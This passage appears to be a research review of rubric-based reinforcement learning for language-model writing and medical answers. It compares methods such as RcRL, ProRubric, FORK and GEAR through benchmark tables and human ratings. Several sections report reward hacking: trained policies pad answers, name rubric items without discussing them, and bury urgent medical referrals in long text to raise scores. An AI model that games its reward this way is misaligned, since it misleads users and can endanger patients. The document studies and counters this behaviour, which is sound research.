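The team's remedy, RcRL, changes how the judge scores stories and when each criterion takes effect. The policy writes eight stories for a prompt, and the judge compares every pair on a single criterion. A story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, so one that beats five receives 5/7, or 0.71.

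Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, before training on the first alone can do harm. The newest criterion has half of the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With three criteria, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. When the thirteenth is added, each of the earlier twelve has a weight of 1/24, or about 4%.

Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward is always one half. The score therefore has no ceiling for the policy to reach. The average can't rise misleadingly during training, but it also can't show real progress, so the team has to measure that separately.

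Pairwise comparison takes many more judgments than the baseline. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so comparing them on all 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt, whereas the baseline needs only eight scores. Motwani and colleagues suggest replacing the full set with a tournament. Jia and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by comparing every answer with one picked at random from the group.

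The judge in RcRL is a frozen copy of the model from before training. This can work if recognizing the better of two stories is easier than writing it. In a test of this, the model wrote several stories for a prompt and chose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen story better than a single attempt more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model.

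The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let Δ be the difference in quality between two stories and q the probability that the judge picks the better one. Compared with choosing at random, the expected gain from using the judge is

gain = average of |Δ| × (q − ½)

If the stories differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge is right 65% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.5) = 0.03. Motwani and colleagues prove that, for an idealized version of the training update, a small enough step improves quality in proportion to this gain. The gain turns negative if the judge comes to prefer the worse story. It disappears if the judge can no longer tell the stories apart or if they all become equally good, so variety matters for training as well as for readers.

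### Results in fiction

RcRL kept improving for 1,300 steps. Its entropy stayed at 93% of the starting value, and its repetition score fell to 7.5. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won against the untrained one. Creative Writing v3 is a public test with 32 fiction prompts.

| Test and judge | Fixed rubric | RcRL |
|---|---|---|
| FictionBench, GPT-5.2 | 57.5% | 73.9% |
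| Creative Writing v3, GPT-5.2 | 61.1% | 69.3% |
| Creative Writing v3, Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.7% | 59.2% |
| Creative Writing v3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.9% | 65.4% |

In a direct comparison on FictionBench, RcRL beat the fixed-rubric model 71.4% of the time. The gains were smaller when judges scored stories individually. On LechMazur, the fixed rubric raised the score from 77.0 to 80.3, and RcRL raised it to 80.9. Claude Opus 4.5 usually picked RcRL's stories in comparisons but gave them a lower average rubric score than the untrained model's stories (40.0 against 40.8).

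Three professional annotators also compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred RcRL's story 70.5% of the time. Its lead was smallest on coherence, where they preferred it 61.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, which is fairly high for fiction. But the other story in each pair came from the untrained model, so it is unclear whether the annotators would have liked the fixed-rubric model's stories just as much.

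In one example, the prompt describes a former hacker on a first date and requires the story to take place almost entirely in the hacker's thoughts. The untrained model's story repeats a passage about banned playing cards nearly word for word. The trained model's story avoids the repetition and gives the date more personality, but it relies heavily on spoken dialogue, despite the prompt. It also ends by explaining the lesson the hacker has learned, although one of the 13 criteria discourages moralizing conclusions.

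### The same method in medicine

Motwani and colleagues also applied RcRL to HealthBench, adding a criterion every 50 steps. They used the same model and nearly the same settings as for fiction, so the results give unusually direct evidence of how the two domains differ. The table's rubric score for fiction is GPT-5.2's grade on Creative Writing v3, where the untrained model scored 45.4. The HealthBench figures are gains over the untrained model.

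| Training reward | FictionBench win rate | Rubric score for fiction | HealthBench | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, scored | 57.5% | 48.5 | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| All criteria at once, compared in pairs | 69.6% | 47.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Criteria added in turn, scored | 55.7% | 49.8 | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Criteria added in turn, compared in pairs (RcRL) | 73.9% | 50.1 | +14.6% | +25.4% |

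Comparing stories in pairs accounts for most of the improvement on FictionBench. In medicine, most of the improvement comes from adding the criteria in turn, and pairwise comparison contributes only 1.2 points on the full benchmark. The team attributes this difference to medical criteria being easier to verify. A judge can meaningfully score whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects. Whether a story has a clear plot structure is harder to score in isolation, so comparing it with another story is more informative.

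The explanation is plausible, but the tests also measure success differently. FictionBench compares stories, as the pairwise reward does, while HealthBench scores each answer separately. When GPT-5.2 scored each story separately, the pairwise reward made little difference for fiction too, adding 0.3 points when the criteria were introduced in turn and subtracting 0.9 when they were all present from the start. Part of the apparent difference between domains may therefore come from the tests. A pairwise test of the medical answers would help settle this.

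The benefit of adding criteria in turn is also uncertain in fiction. FictionBench uses 40 pairs of stories per evaluation, with seven verdicts on each, so a win rate near 70% can have a standard error of up to about 7 points. The difference between RcRL and pairwise comparison with the full list is only 4.3 points. The evidence for an effect on variety is better, since entropy fell to 83% of its starting value within 300 steps when the full list was used from the start.

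The order of the criteria doesn't seem to matter much on FictionBench, where models trained with three random orders did as well as the one trained with the team's own order or better, with win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. On Creative Writing v3, the same three models won 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1% of comparisons with the untrained model. The first random order therefore produced a large gain on one fiction test and almost none on the other.

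In medicine, RcRL's 13 general criteria even did better than instance-specific rubrics. They led slightly on the full benchmark, where instance-specific rubrics gained 13.5%, and by a large margin on the Consensus subset, where instance-specific rubrics gained only 10.5%. The list starts with factual correctness, harmful advice and invented details, while completeness comes fifth. This gives accuracy a priority it lacked in the medical rubrics in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. But the criteria are based partly on HealthBench's own rubrics, and the paper reports no rubric-free comparison or adjustment for length, so some of the gain may come from the padding found in other medical experiments.

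### Practical writing and fiction

Rubric training may affect a business report differently from a short story. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained two Qwen3 models on 17,444 writing prompts, with a rubric for each prompt, and tested them on two benchmarks. WritingBench covers many practical kinds of writing and scores each text against criteria for its prompt, much as the training reward did. Creative Writing v3 contains only fiction.

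| Training | WritingBench, 4B | Fiction, 4B | WritingBench, 14B | Fiction, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 56.1 | 40.3 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| Imitation of good answers | 66.4 | 33.0 | 73.3 | 60.6 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 70.9 | 43.3 | 76.9 | 64.9 |
| RISE-RL | 72.2 | 46.7 | 77.4 | 71.0 |

Ordinary rubric training raised WritingBench scores by about 14 points for both models. It raised the smaller model's fiction score by only 3 points and left the larger model's unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged the fiction, rated the smaller model lower on coherence and style after training, even though its total score rose. With further training, from step 340 to step 400, the WritingBench score stayed at 71.9 while the fiction score fell from 44.6 to 42.5.

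RISE-RL, the team's own method, gives the policy temporary hints. After the policy has written eight answers, the system multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of answers that failed it, and picks up to five criteria with the highest results. The policy then writes eight more answers with these criteria added to the prompt. The system keeps only those that score above the first eight's average on the full rubric, and trains the policy to produce them without the hints.

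The training concentrates on words that the policy would be unlikely to write unaided. If p is the probability of a token given only the original prompt, the loss is

−log( p / (p + 0.1) )

and its pull on log p has the strength 0.1 / (p + 0.1). This is 0.91 for a token with a probability of 1% but only 0.10 for one with a probability of 90%, so the policy spends little effort on what it already does. In the 4B writing run, the hints stopped after 80 of 280 steps.

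Hou and colleagues also report that RISE-RL made the fiction 5.8% more diverse. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro two sets of six stories for the same prompt and asked it to rate, on a scale from −3 to 3, which set varied more in features such as structure, voice and imagery. They then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the percentage from those. If the untrained model scored near the middle, a 5.8% increase is about 0.17 points on the original scale, where 1 means a slight difference. This is evidence that training didn't reduce variety, but it hardly shows a noticeable increase.

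One prompt requires a scene from a gladiator's day without combat. The 14B model's story scored 12.1 before training and 12.0 after ordinary rubric training. The story written after that training is full of Latin terms that look like historical detail, but it calls the slaves' barracks by the word for a hospital. The RISE-RL story did better on 12 of 13 positive qualities, although it contains a fight and ends with a short summary.

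### Criteria aimed at flaws

Criteria that penalize flaws restrict a writer less than criteria that describe desirable qualities. For example, a writer can meet a criterion that penalizes an unexplained plot twist by preparing the twist, explaining it later or cutting it. Tian and colleagues tested this idea with RARE, which replaces a criterion once all eight of the model's current answers receive full marks on it. The new criterion can reward a desirable quality or penalize a flaw that some of the answers show.

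The policy, again a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote video scripts. In one group, all eight scripts met the criterion for including the elements the user requested. A replacement criterion checked whether the story explained its supernatural events. One script simply called the ghost a fear of failure, and it dropped from full marks to zero. Another kept full marks because its ending accounted for the earlier clues.

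GPT-5.4 scored the results on twelve fixed measures. The figures average three types of video and, for the rubric methods, four training runs.

| Training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 63.7 |
| Imitation of reference scripts | 44.0 |
| Fixed instance-specific rubrics | 72.0 |
| Replacements that reward qualities | 74.0 |
| Replacements of both kinds | 74.6 |
| Replacements that penalize flaws | 75.8 |

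Fixed rubrics produced most of the gain, and aiming the new criteria at flaws added another 3.8 points. The flaw criteria also stayed useful for longer. When the same prompts came up again later in training, all eight scripts got full marks on 24.5% of the flaw criteria, compared with 34.1% of the criteria that rewarded qualities.

Five doctoral students in computer science compared scripts from the last version, the flaw-based one, with scripts from the fixed-rubric model. Three of them rated each of 60 pairs. The majority preferred the flaw-based version in 38 pairs and the fixed version in 13, and the other nine were ties or had no majority. Counting those nine as half a win each gives the flaw-based version a win rate of 70.8%, with a 95% interval from 60.0% to 80.8%. The study of RcRL lacks this comparison, but the readers here were not specialists in scripts.

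The gains were smaller on general writing. In a separate experiment on WritingBench, fixed rubrics raised the average score from 8.22 to 8.26 out of 10, and RARE raised it to 8.34. The untrained model already scored well, so it had less room to improve than the models Hou and colleagues trained.

Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) found in *POLARIS* that their rubric for long stories needed to penalize flaws. When they optimized models for the rubric's positive qualities, the models consistently produced purple prose, so the team added a penalty for overwrought language. The final rubric awards up to 100 points for six qualities, including character, voice and narrative arc, and deducts up to 151 for ten kinds of fault.

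When a rubric penalizes mistakes, a short story can score higher than a longer one of the same quality because it has fewer sentences in which to make mistakes. This is the reverse of the problem in medicine, where rubrics that mostly reward content encourage long answers. The team therefore scaled down the reward for short texts, so that a story a quarter of the requested length receives half the reward it would otherwise have earned.

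POLARIS also adds a human-written story to each group of five stories from the policy, to keep the group from settling on a single level of quality. The human story does not affect the group's average, but it gets its own advantage of up to 0.4 × (its score − the average) / (the standard deviation). If the policy's stories average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a human story that scores 0.50 gets an advantage of up to 1.6, and the update pulls the policy toward it.

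The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 published stories and prompts reconstructed from them, for just under $500. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the model's score on the training rubric rose from 18.5 to 49.7 with ordinary GRPO and to 52.1 with the human stories. On requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, it rose from −11.8 to 37.7 and 44.1, respectively. Most of the improvement comes from the rubric, and the human stories help mainly with long pieces. Each version comes from a single training run.

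In a blinded study, two annotators rated 60 pairs of a prompt and a generated text, one at a time, and the team calculated win rates from their overall scores. Counting ties as half a win, the trained model beat the untrained one 67.5% of the time, with a 95% interval from 55% to 80%. The annotators liked the trained model's voice and its attention to the prompt. They also noted contradictory details, confusing transitions and too much jargon, and one complained that many of the puns felt too "try hard". The penalty for overwrought prose evidently hadn't eliminated it. Some prompts asked for nonfiction, such as the background section of a research paper, so the result covers more than stories.

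### Showing the rubric to the writer

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric in the prompt with each request and uses the same rubric for the reward. Most rubric training leaves the criteria out of the policy's prompt. To write a rubric, a model lists 15 to 20 qualities that could matter for the request, merges them into 5 to 8 and describes each level of performance. A small second model learns to write rubrics for new requests, so users don't have to supply them.

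The team trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in two stages. The models first imitated answers from a larger model on about 15,000 prompts, then trained with rubric rewards on about 4,000 more. On WritingBench, the 4B model's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863 and the 8B model's from 0.713 to 0.871. Scores in literature and art improved at least as much as those in the practical domains, rising from 0.64 to 0.84 for the 4B model.

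These gains are larger than those in the other studies, but they don't isolate the effect of a rubric reward, because only the trained models had a rubric to read during the test. The imitation stage also matters. Rubrics from the three-step procedure led to a score 0.097 higher than rubrics written in one go, and this advantage was just as large before the reward training began. The scores came from WritingBench's own critic model, which has 7 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also used four other model evaluators and four human experts, and describe the improvement as robust across evaluators.

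### The case that rubrics help writing

These studies reasonably support the use of rubrics. In all five, the developers' recommended methods beat the untrained model on the main tests of writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which compares four domains, found no damage in writing. Training models to imitate good texts did much worse in three of the studies. It lowered fiction scores for Hou and colleagues, reduced script quality by 20 points for Tian and colleagues, and dropped the POLARIS model's score from 18.5 to −60.6. A rubric lets the policy improve its own way of writing without having to copy someone else's.

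Most of this evidence, however, comes from language models judging other models' writing.

| Study | Main model judges | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 | Three professionals, 500 pairs, compared with the untrained model |
| Hou and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None reported |
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 | Five doctoral students, 60 pairs, compared with a fixed rubric |
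| Rajendhran and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Two annotators, 60 prompt–text pairs rated separately, compared with the untrained model and a larger one |
| Zhao and colleagues | A 7-billion-parameter critic | Four experts |

Some of the model judges' rankings are hard to believe. Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on fixed rubrics, and its scripts scored 72.0, against 67.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The smaller Writer-R1 model narrowly beat Kimi-K2, a far larger model, on WritingBench. The more likely explanation is that the tests reward features taught in training, such as dense detail or a certain format, although small models can become very good at a narrow task.

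POLARIS allows a rough check of this suspicion. Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the judge in training, compared stories from many models, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, which can be used to estimate how often one model would beat another. POLARIS received 1,419, the untrained model 1,086 and Qwen3.5-27B, which is three times as large, 1,285. On the usual Elo scale, POLARIS should then win about 87% of comparisons with the untrained model and 68% with Qwen3.5-27B. The two annotators' ratings gave it win rates of 67.5% and 51.2%. The prompts differed, so the figures needn't match exactly, but the model judge appears to have overstated the improvement considerably. In the study of RcRL, by contrast, GPT-5.2 and the annotators produced similar figures, 73.9% and 70.5%.

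The available results from human readers are encouraging. Three studies report how often readers preferred the trained model's writing to a weaker version's, and the figure was about 70% in each. Rajendhran and colleagues come closest to testing a fixed rubric with human readers, since their criteria didn't change during training and adding human stories made only a modest difference to most scores. But their rubric devotes more points to faults than to virtues, so the result may not hold for the usual rubric that lists desirable qualities.

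None of these comparisons can detect a loss of variety between stories. The professionals and the students chose the better of two texts for one prompt, and the POLARIS annotators rated each text separately. A model that gave every story the same wistful narrator and hopeful ending could win most such comparisons, and readers would notice the sameness only after several stories. The evidence on variety comes from entropy, counts of repeated phrases and DeepSeek's ratings of sets of stories. To find out whether rubric training makes fiction noticeably more uniform, researchers would need to give the same readers many stories from each model.

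## Four domains compared under one training recipe

The studies described so far differ in their models, prompts, judges and tests, so any of these could explain a contrast between medicine and fiction. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* removes much of this uncertainty by training Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B separately on medicine, science, dialogue and writing, with the same algorithm, the same training judge and a weighted sum of the criteria. It repeated each 300-step run with three random seeds. Answers longer than 4,096 tokens lost up to half a point of reward, so the recipe already discouraged extreme length.

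Dialogue here means general requests to a chatbot. The four domains don't include instruction following, where the prompt itself supplies most of the criteria.

### Coverage and appropriateness

"Coverage" is the team's name for the usual rubric score. In medicine, this is the HealthBench score under each conversation's own criteria. The second measure, "appropriateness", is whether the answer makes the right decision for this user and states it clearly. In medicine, the team scored it with the HealthBench Consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training.

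The 4-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during medical training, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the one-sentence prompt "My baby has a fever." with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One requires an emergency referral that isn't too wordy or indirect, and the other requires asking for missing information or explaining what to do in the likely scenarios.

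No such criteria exist for the other domains. The team therefore wrote four general ones and applied them to 200 prompts in each of the four domains:

- The answer deals with the main request before any extra material.
- It adapts to the circumstances the user described.
- It includes only material that helps, without repetition.
- It separates well-supported claims from uncertain ones.

The score is the average over the four criteria, on a 100-point scale. Medicine has two appropriateness scores, which fell by 28.1 points on the physicians' criteria and 28.9 on the general ones.

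DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on both sets of criteria. Its agreement with physicians, measured by F1, is 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. The fall on the physicians' criteria varied by judge, from 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge. No people rated the trained models' answers. A decline is not inevitable, since scores on HealthBench Consensus rose in the experiments by Motwani and colleagues.

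### Results by domain

The table shows how training changed the 4-billion-parameter model. The appropriateness figures use the four general criteria. The last two columns show the share of decided pairs in which each of two judges, comparing answers without a rubric, preferred the untrained model's answer to the trained model's. A pair counts as decided if the judge chose the same answer whichever one came first.

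| Domain | Appropriateness | Benchmarks | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | HealthBench +5.8, MedQA −2.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | GPQA-Diamond +3.6, ResearchQA +11.1 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | Arena-Hard +4.4 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | WritingBench +15.3, Creative Writing v3 +7.2 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

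Scores rose on six of the seven benchmarks, but appropriateness fell in medicine, so the benchmarks alone overstate how broadly training helped. The GPQA-Diamond gain is also uncertain, because one of the three runs scored below the untrained model (39.4 against 41.1), while the other two scored 46.8 and 48.0. The changes in appropriateness were more consistent, ranging from −31.1 to −26.5 in medicine and from +13.9 to +19.5 in writing.

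Training helped most clearly in writing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never chose the untrained model's text in 300 pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in only four. In medicine, both judges favored the untrained model, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not pick a winner in nearly a third of the pairs.

In science, the judges reached opposite conclusions about the same answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 and the trained one in 15, and was undecided on the rest. Yet when DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the general criteria one at a time, it too found the trained model's answers padded. The share that met the criterion against unhelpful or repeated material fell by 35 to 36 points. Since that criterion makes up a quarter of the score, it accounts for about 9 of the 12 to 13 points of appropriateness lost on these prompts. Most of the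 remaining loss came from adapting less to the user's circumstances. Slightly more answers dealt with the main request first.

The science answers had therefore become more complete and less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have favored the added completeness despite the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. Readers might also disagree, since a student surveying a field wants a more complete answer than a researcher with one quick question. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model in most decided pairs, and its loss of appropriateness came mostly from the same criterion as in science. Medicine is the only domain where appropriateness and both judges' preferences indicate worse answers after training.

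The order of the domains varies across other experiments. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weighted sum and used GPT-5.4, without a rubric, to compare its answers with the untrained model's. The trained model won only 3.1% of comparisons in medicine but 38.6% in science. In *Rubric Dropout*, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a weak judge, science did worse. The model's rubric scores from a stronger judge peaked and then fell in both domains. Over steps 400 to 600, they averaged 17 points below the peak in science and 3 points below it in medicine. The weak judge's errors may have caused much of the decline.

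### Why easy criteria can replace an important one

The team blames the weighted sum, because it lets an answer make up for a missed criterion by meeting others. Suppose a rubric for an urgent medical question has ten equally weighted criteria, with four about the emergency, three about possible causes and three about the tests to expect. Answer A meets every criterion except referral to emergency care, one of the four emergency criteria. Answer B meets all the criteria about the emergency and the causes but none about the tests.

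| Answer | Weighted sum | Credit only for complete groups |
|---|---|---|
| A, without the referral | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B, without the tests | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With a weighted sum, training favors A, even though A never sends the patient to the hospital. If a group of criteria earns credit only when the answer meets all of them, A gets no credit for the emergency group and B scores higher.

The difference also shows in how much the policy gains by improving on one criterion. Let pᵢ be the probability that an answer meets criterion i, wᵢ its weight and W the total weight. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward rises with pᵢ at the rate

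wᵢ / W

If the criterion belongs to a group with total weight Wₖ, and the policy meets each criterion independently, the rate under grouping is

(Wₖ / W) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group)

In the example, meeting any criterion adds 0.1 to the reward under a weighted sum, whatever else the answer contains. Under grouping, the referral adds 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.29 on average if the policy meets each of the other three emergency criteria 90% of the time, but only 0.4 × 0.3³ = 0.01 if it meets each of them 30% of the time. Grouping therefore rewards the policy for finishing a nearly complete group and gives it little for isolated points.

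Under a weighted sum, a reminder to drink fluids can add as much to the reward as a correct decision about urgency, and a policy can learn the reminder far more easily. The team points out that this is an argument about the reward and doesn't prove what a policy will learn in training.

Their remedy, ProRubric, has a model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. The model rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, which names something that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then gives one verdict per group. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups:

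| Group | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Recognizing a possible emergency | 25% |
| Possible causes | 51% |
| Examinations and tests | 15% |
| Clear communication | 9% |

The reward still adds up the groups, so an answer could fail the emergency group and score 0.75.

Before training, the team tested the argument by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. The figures are on a scale of 100.

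| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, merely naming an item raised the score far more than deleting the key recommendation lowered it. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming. But deleting the key recommendation lowered the score only slightly under all three rewards, which doesn't fit well with the idea that grouping protects the most important advice. This is probably because the untrained model's answers seldom completed the relevant group, so there was little credit to lose.

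### Changing one part of the recipe at a time

The way scores are combined may matter much less when nobody trains on them. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the answers and criteria fixed and tried four ways of combining the verdicts. With one judge, accuracy at picking the better of two answers ranged only from 72.2% to 73.2%. They didn't test a rule that gives credit only for complete groups. Training also pushes the policy toward answers that exploit the formula, an effect that a test on fixed answers can't show.

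*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore reports further versions of the medical model, each trained with one main change to the recipe. Appropriateness in this table is scored on the physicians' criteria. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its untrained version, and a larger number means a stronger penalty.

| Training of the 4B medical model | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length, characters |
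|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
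| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Shortening the answers by 42% recovered only about one point of appropriateness. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this doesn't show how answers as short as the untrained model's would score. But length can't be the whole explanation, because ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones and scored nearly 10 points higher.

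The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests, but they didn't help. A strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, mainly by keeping the model close to where it started, and the gain in coverage shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8.

Changing how the reward combined the criteria helped, even with their wording unchanged. Implicit aggregation, where the judge gives the answer one overall score, recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 lost points, and grouping recovered 8.9. Both raised coverage. KMed's length-adjusted results also favored implicit aggregation.

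In these controls, strictness seems to matter less than having the judge assess several criteria together, so that no criterion earns points by itself. This differs somewhat from the conclusion suggested by the example of answers A and B. A version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group scored 36.3, about the same as the strict version, and implicit aggregation doesn't require an answer to meet every criterion either. Putting the whole rubric into one group worked about as well for appropriateness, at 36.9, but coverage was lower and all eight answers received identical rewards about two thirds of the time.

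ProRubric scored 36.8, well above the weighted sum's 26.0 but far below the untrained model's 54.1. With the 8-billion-parameter model, ProRubric scored 45.8, the weighted sum 29.5 and the untrained model 62.5. Judges also compared ProRubric's medical answers with those of the untrained model, without using a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored ProRubric in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna favored the untrained model in 80%. ProRubric's answers remained more than three times as long as the untrained model's, because adding material could still complete another group.

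Adding a mild KL penalty to ProRubric gave a better compromise, with coverage rising by 3.9 points and appropriateness falling by 6.1. With the same penalty, the weighted sum raised coverage by only 1.1 points and lowered appropriateness by 26.2, which is strong evidence that how the criteria are combined matters.

Imitation did even better in medicine. The team trained the same model to copy answers that each had the best rubric score among six samples. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score of 35.1 was about the same as ProRubric's. Choosing answers by rubric score evidently did no harm here. But imitation damaged other abilities, lowering MedQA by 5.7 points and GPQA-Diamond by 5.1.

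The result was weaker in science. Implicit aggregation and verbatim grouping each recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 lost points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Rewriting the science criteria one by one without grouping them also recovered little, so both the grouping and ProRubric's rewritten descriptions mattered.

### Missing criteria as a rival explanation

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the harm in medicine to criteria missing from the rubrics, mainly penalties for mistakes and padding. If they are right, a weighted sum should work much better once the rubric includes those criteria.

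One experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports this view. It added a single criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The criterion's weight was between a fifth and a half of the original criteria's combined weight. With a weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it had with grouping. ProRubric with the same addition reached 43.1.

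The extra criterion alone added 8.2 points, ProRubric alone added 10.8, and the two together added 17.1. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, so both explanations are probably partly right. But the extra criterion requires almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so this test favored it.

Ryu and colleagues found much less benefit from adding criteria to a weighted sum. Their medical prompts came from RubricHub, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used. In one version, they added a criterion against unnecessary material and another against false claims. In another version, they raised the weights of absence-based criteria. GPT-5.4 again judged the responses without a rubric.

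| Reward | Wins over the untrained model | Coverage | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3.1% | 35.7 | 9,195 |
| Two criteria added | 4.3% | 37.6 | 8,457 |
| Absence-based criteria given more weight | 8.5% | 36.4 | 9,106 |
| FORK | 68.0% | 32.5 | 3,533 |

The two added criteria helped somewhat more on HealthBench prompts, where the win rate rose from 7.1% to 18.5%, but judges still mostly preferred the untrained model.

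FORK, the team's own method, also scores the parts of the answer that no criterion mentions. It splits the answer into units of about one sentence, and a judge decides whether each is necessary and factually correct. Precision P is the share of units that are both, and R is the ordinary rubric coverage. The version in the table uses their harmonic mean as the reward:

reward = 2PR / (P + R)

If an answer covers 90% of the rubric but only 30% of its sentences are necessary and correct, the reward is 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.60. In science, a version that gives coverage slightly more weight raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5%.

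A criterion against padding applies only once to the whole answer. An answer that already fails it gets no further penalty for more padding, and the extra text may still meet other criteria. Precision, by contrast, falls with every unnecessary or false sentence. This could explain why FORK worked and the added criteria did not.

Most of the reduction in padding seems to come from the sentence-level check rather than the harmonic mean. When Ryu and colleagues used an ordinary average of precision and coverage, precision was 55.3%, slightly higher than the 53.2% with the harmonic mean, but coverage was 26.2% instead of 32.5%. The harmonic mean mainly kept the policy from sacrificing coverage for precision. These results support the view that ordinary rubrics lack an effective penalty for bad content, though just adding a line to the rubric may not supply one.

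### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Some criteria make sense only if the answer also meets another criterion. An explanation of why doctors start with a partial dose of bicarbonate has little value if the answer then recommends the wrong dose. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents these dependencies as a graph. A model draws the links between each rubric's criteria before training, and they stay the same for every answer to the prompt.

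Their method, GEAR, reduces the credit for a criterion when the answer probably fails its prerequisite. If the judge gives criterion i a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, and q is the adjusted score of its prerequisite, the adjusted score of criterion i is

qᵢ = pᵢ × [ q + (1 − q) × λ ]

If a criterion has several prerequisites, the bracket appears once for each. λ is the share of the credit that remains when the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. For example, a penalty for omitting caveats might apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

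Suppose the judge gives the bicarbonate explanation 0.9 but the dose 0.1. With a strong link, the explanation's score falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25, whereas a weighted sum would use the full 0.9.

Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with a weighted sum and with a hard rule that removes all credit for a criterion when its prerequisite fails. The results below are averages over three runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

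| Reward | HealthBench (500 prompts) | WritingBench | PLawBench (legal cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Hard rule | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |

The hard rule did worse than the sum, probably because one mistaken verdict on a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it. In 300 human-labeled cases, the hard rule kept only 23% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, while GEAR kept 65%. Rearranging the links at random lowered the HealthBench score to 55.8, so the links themselves also matter.

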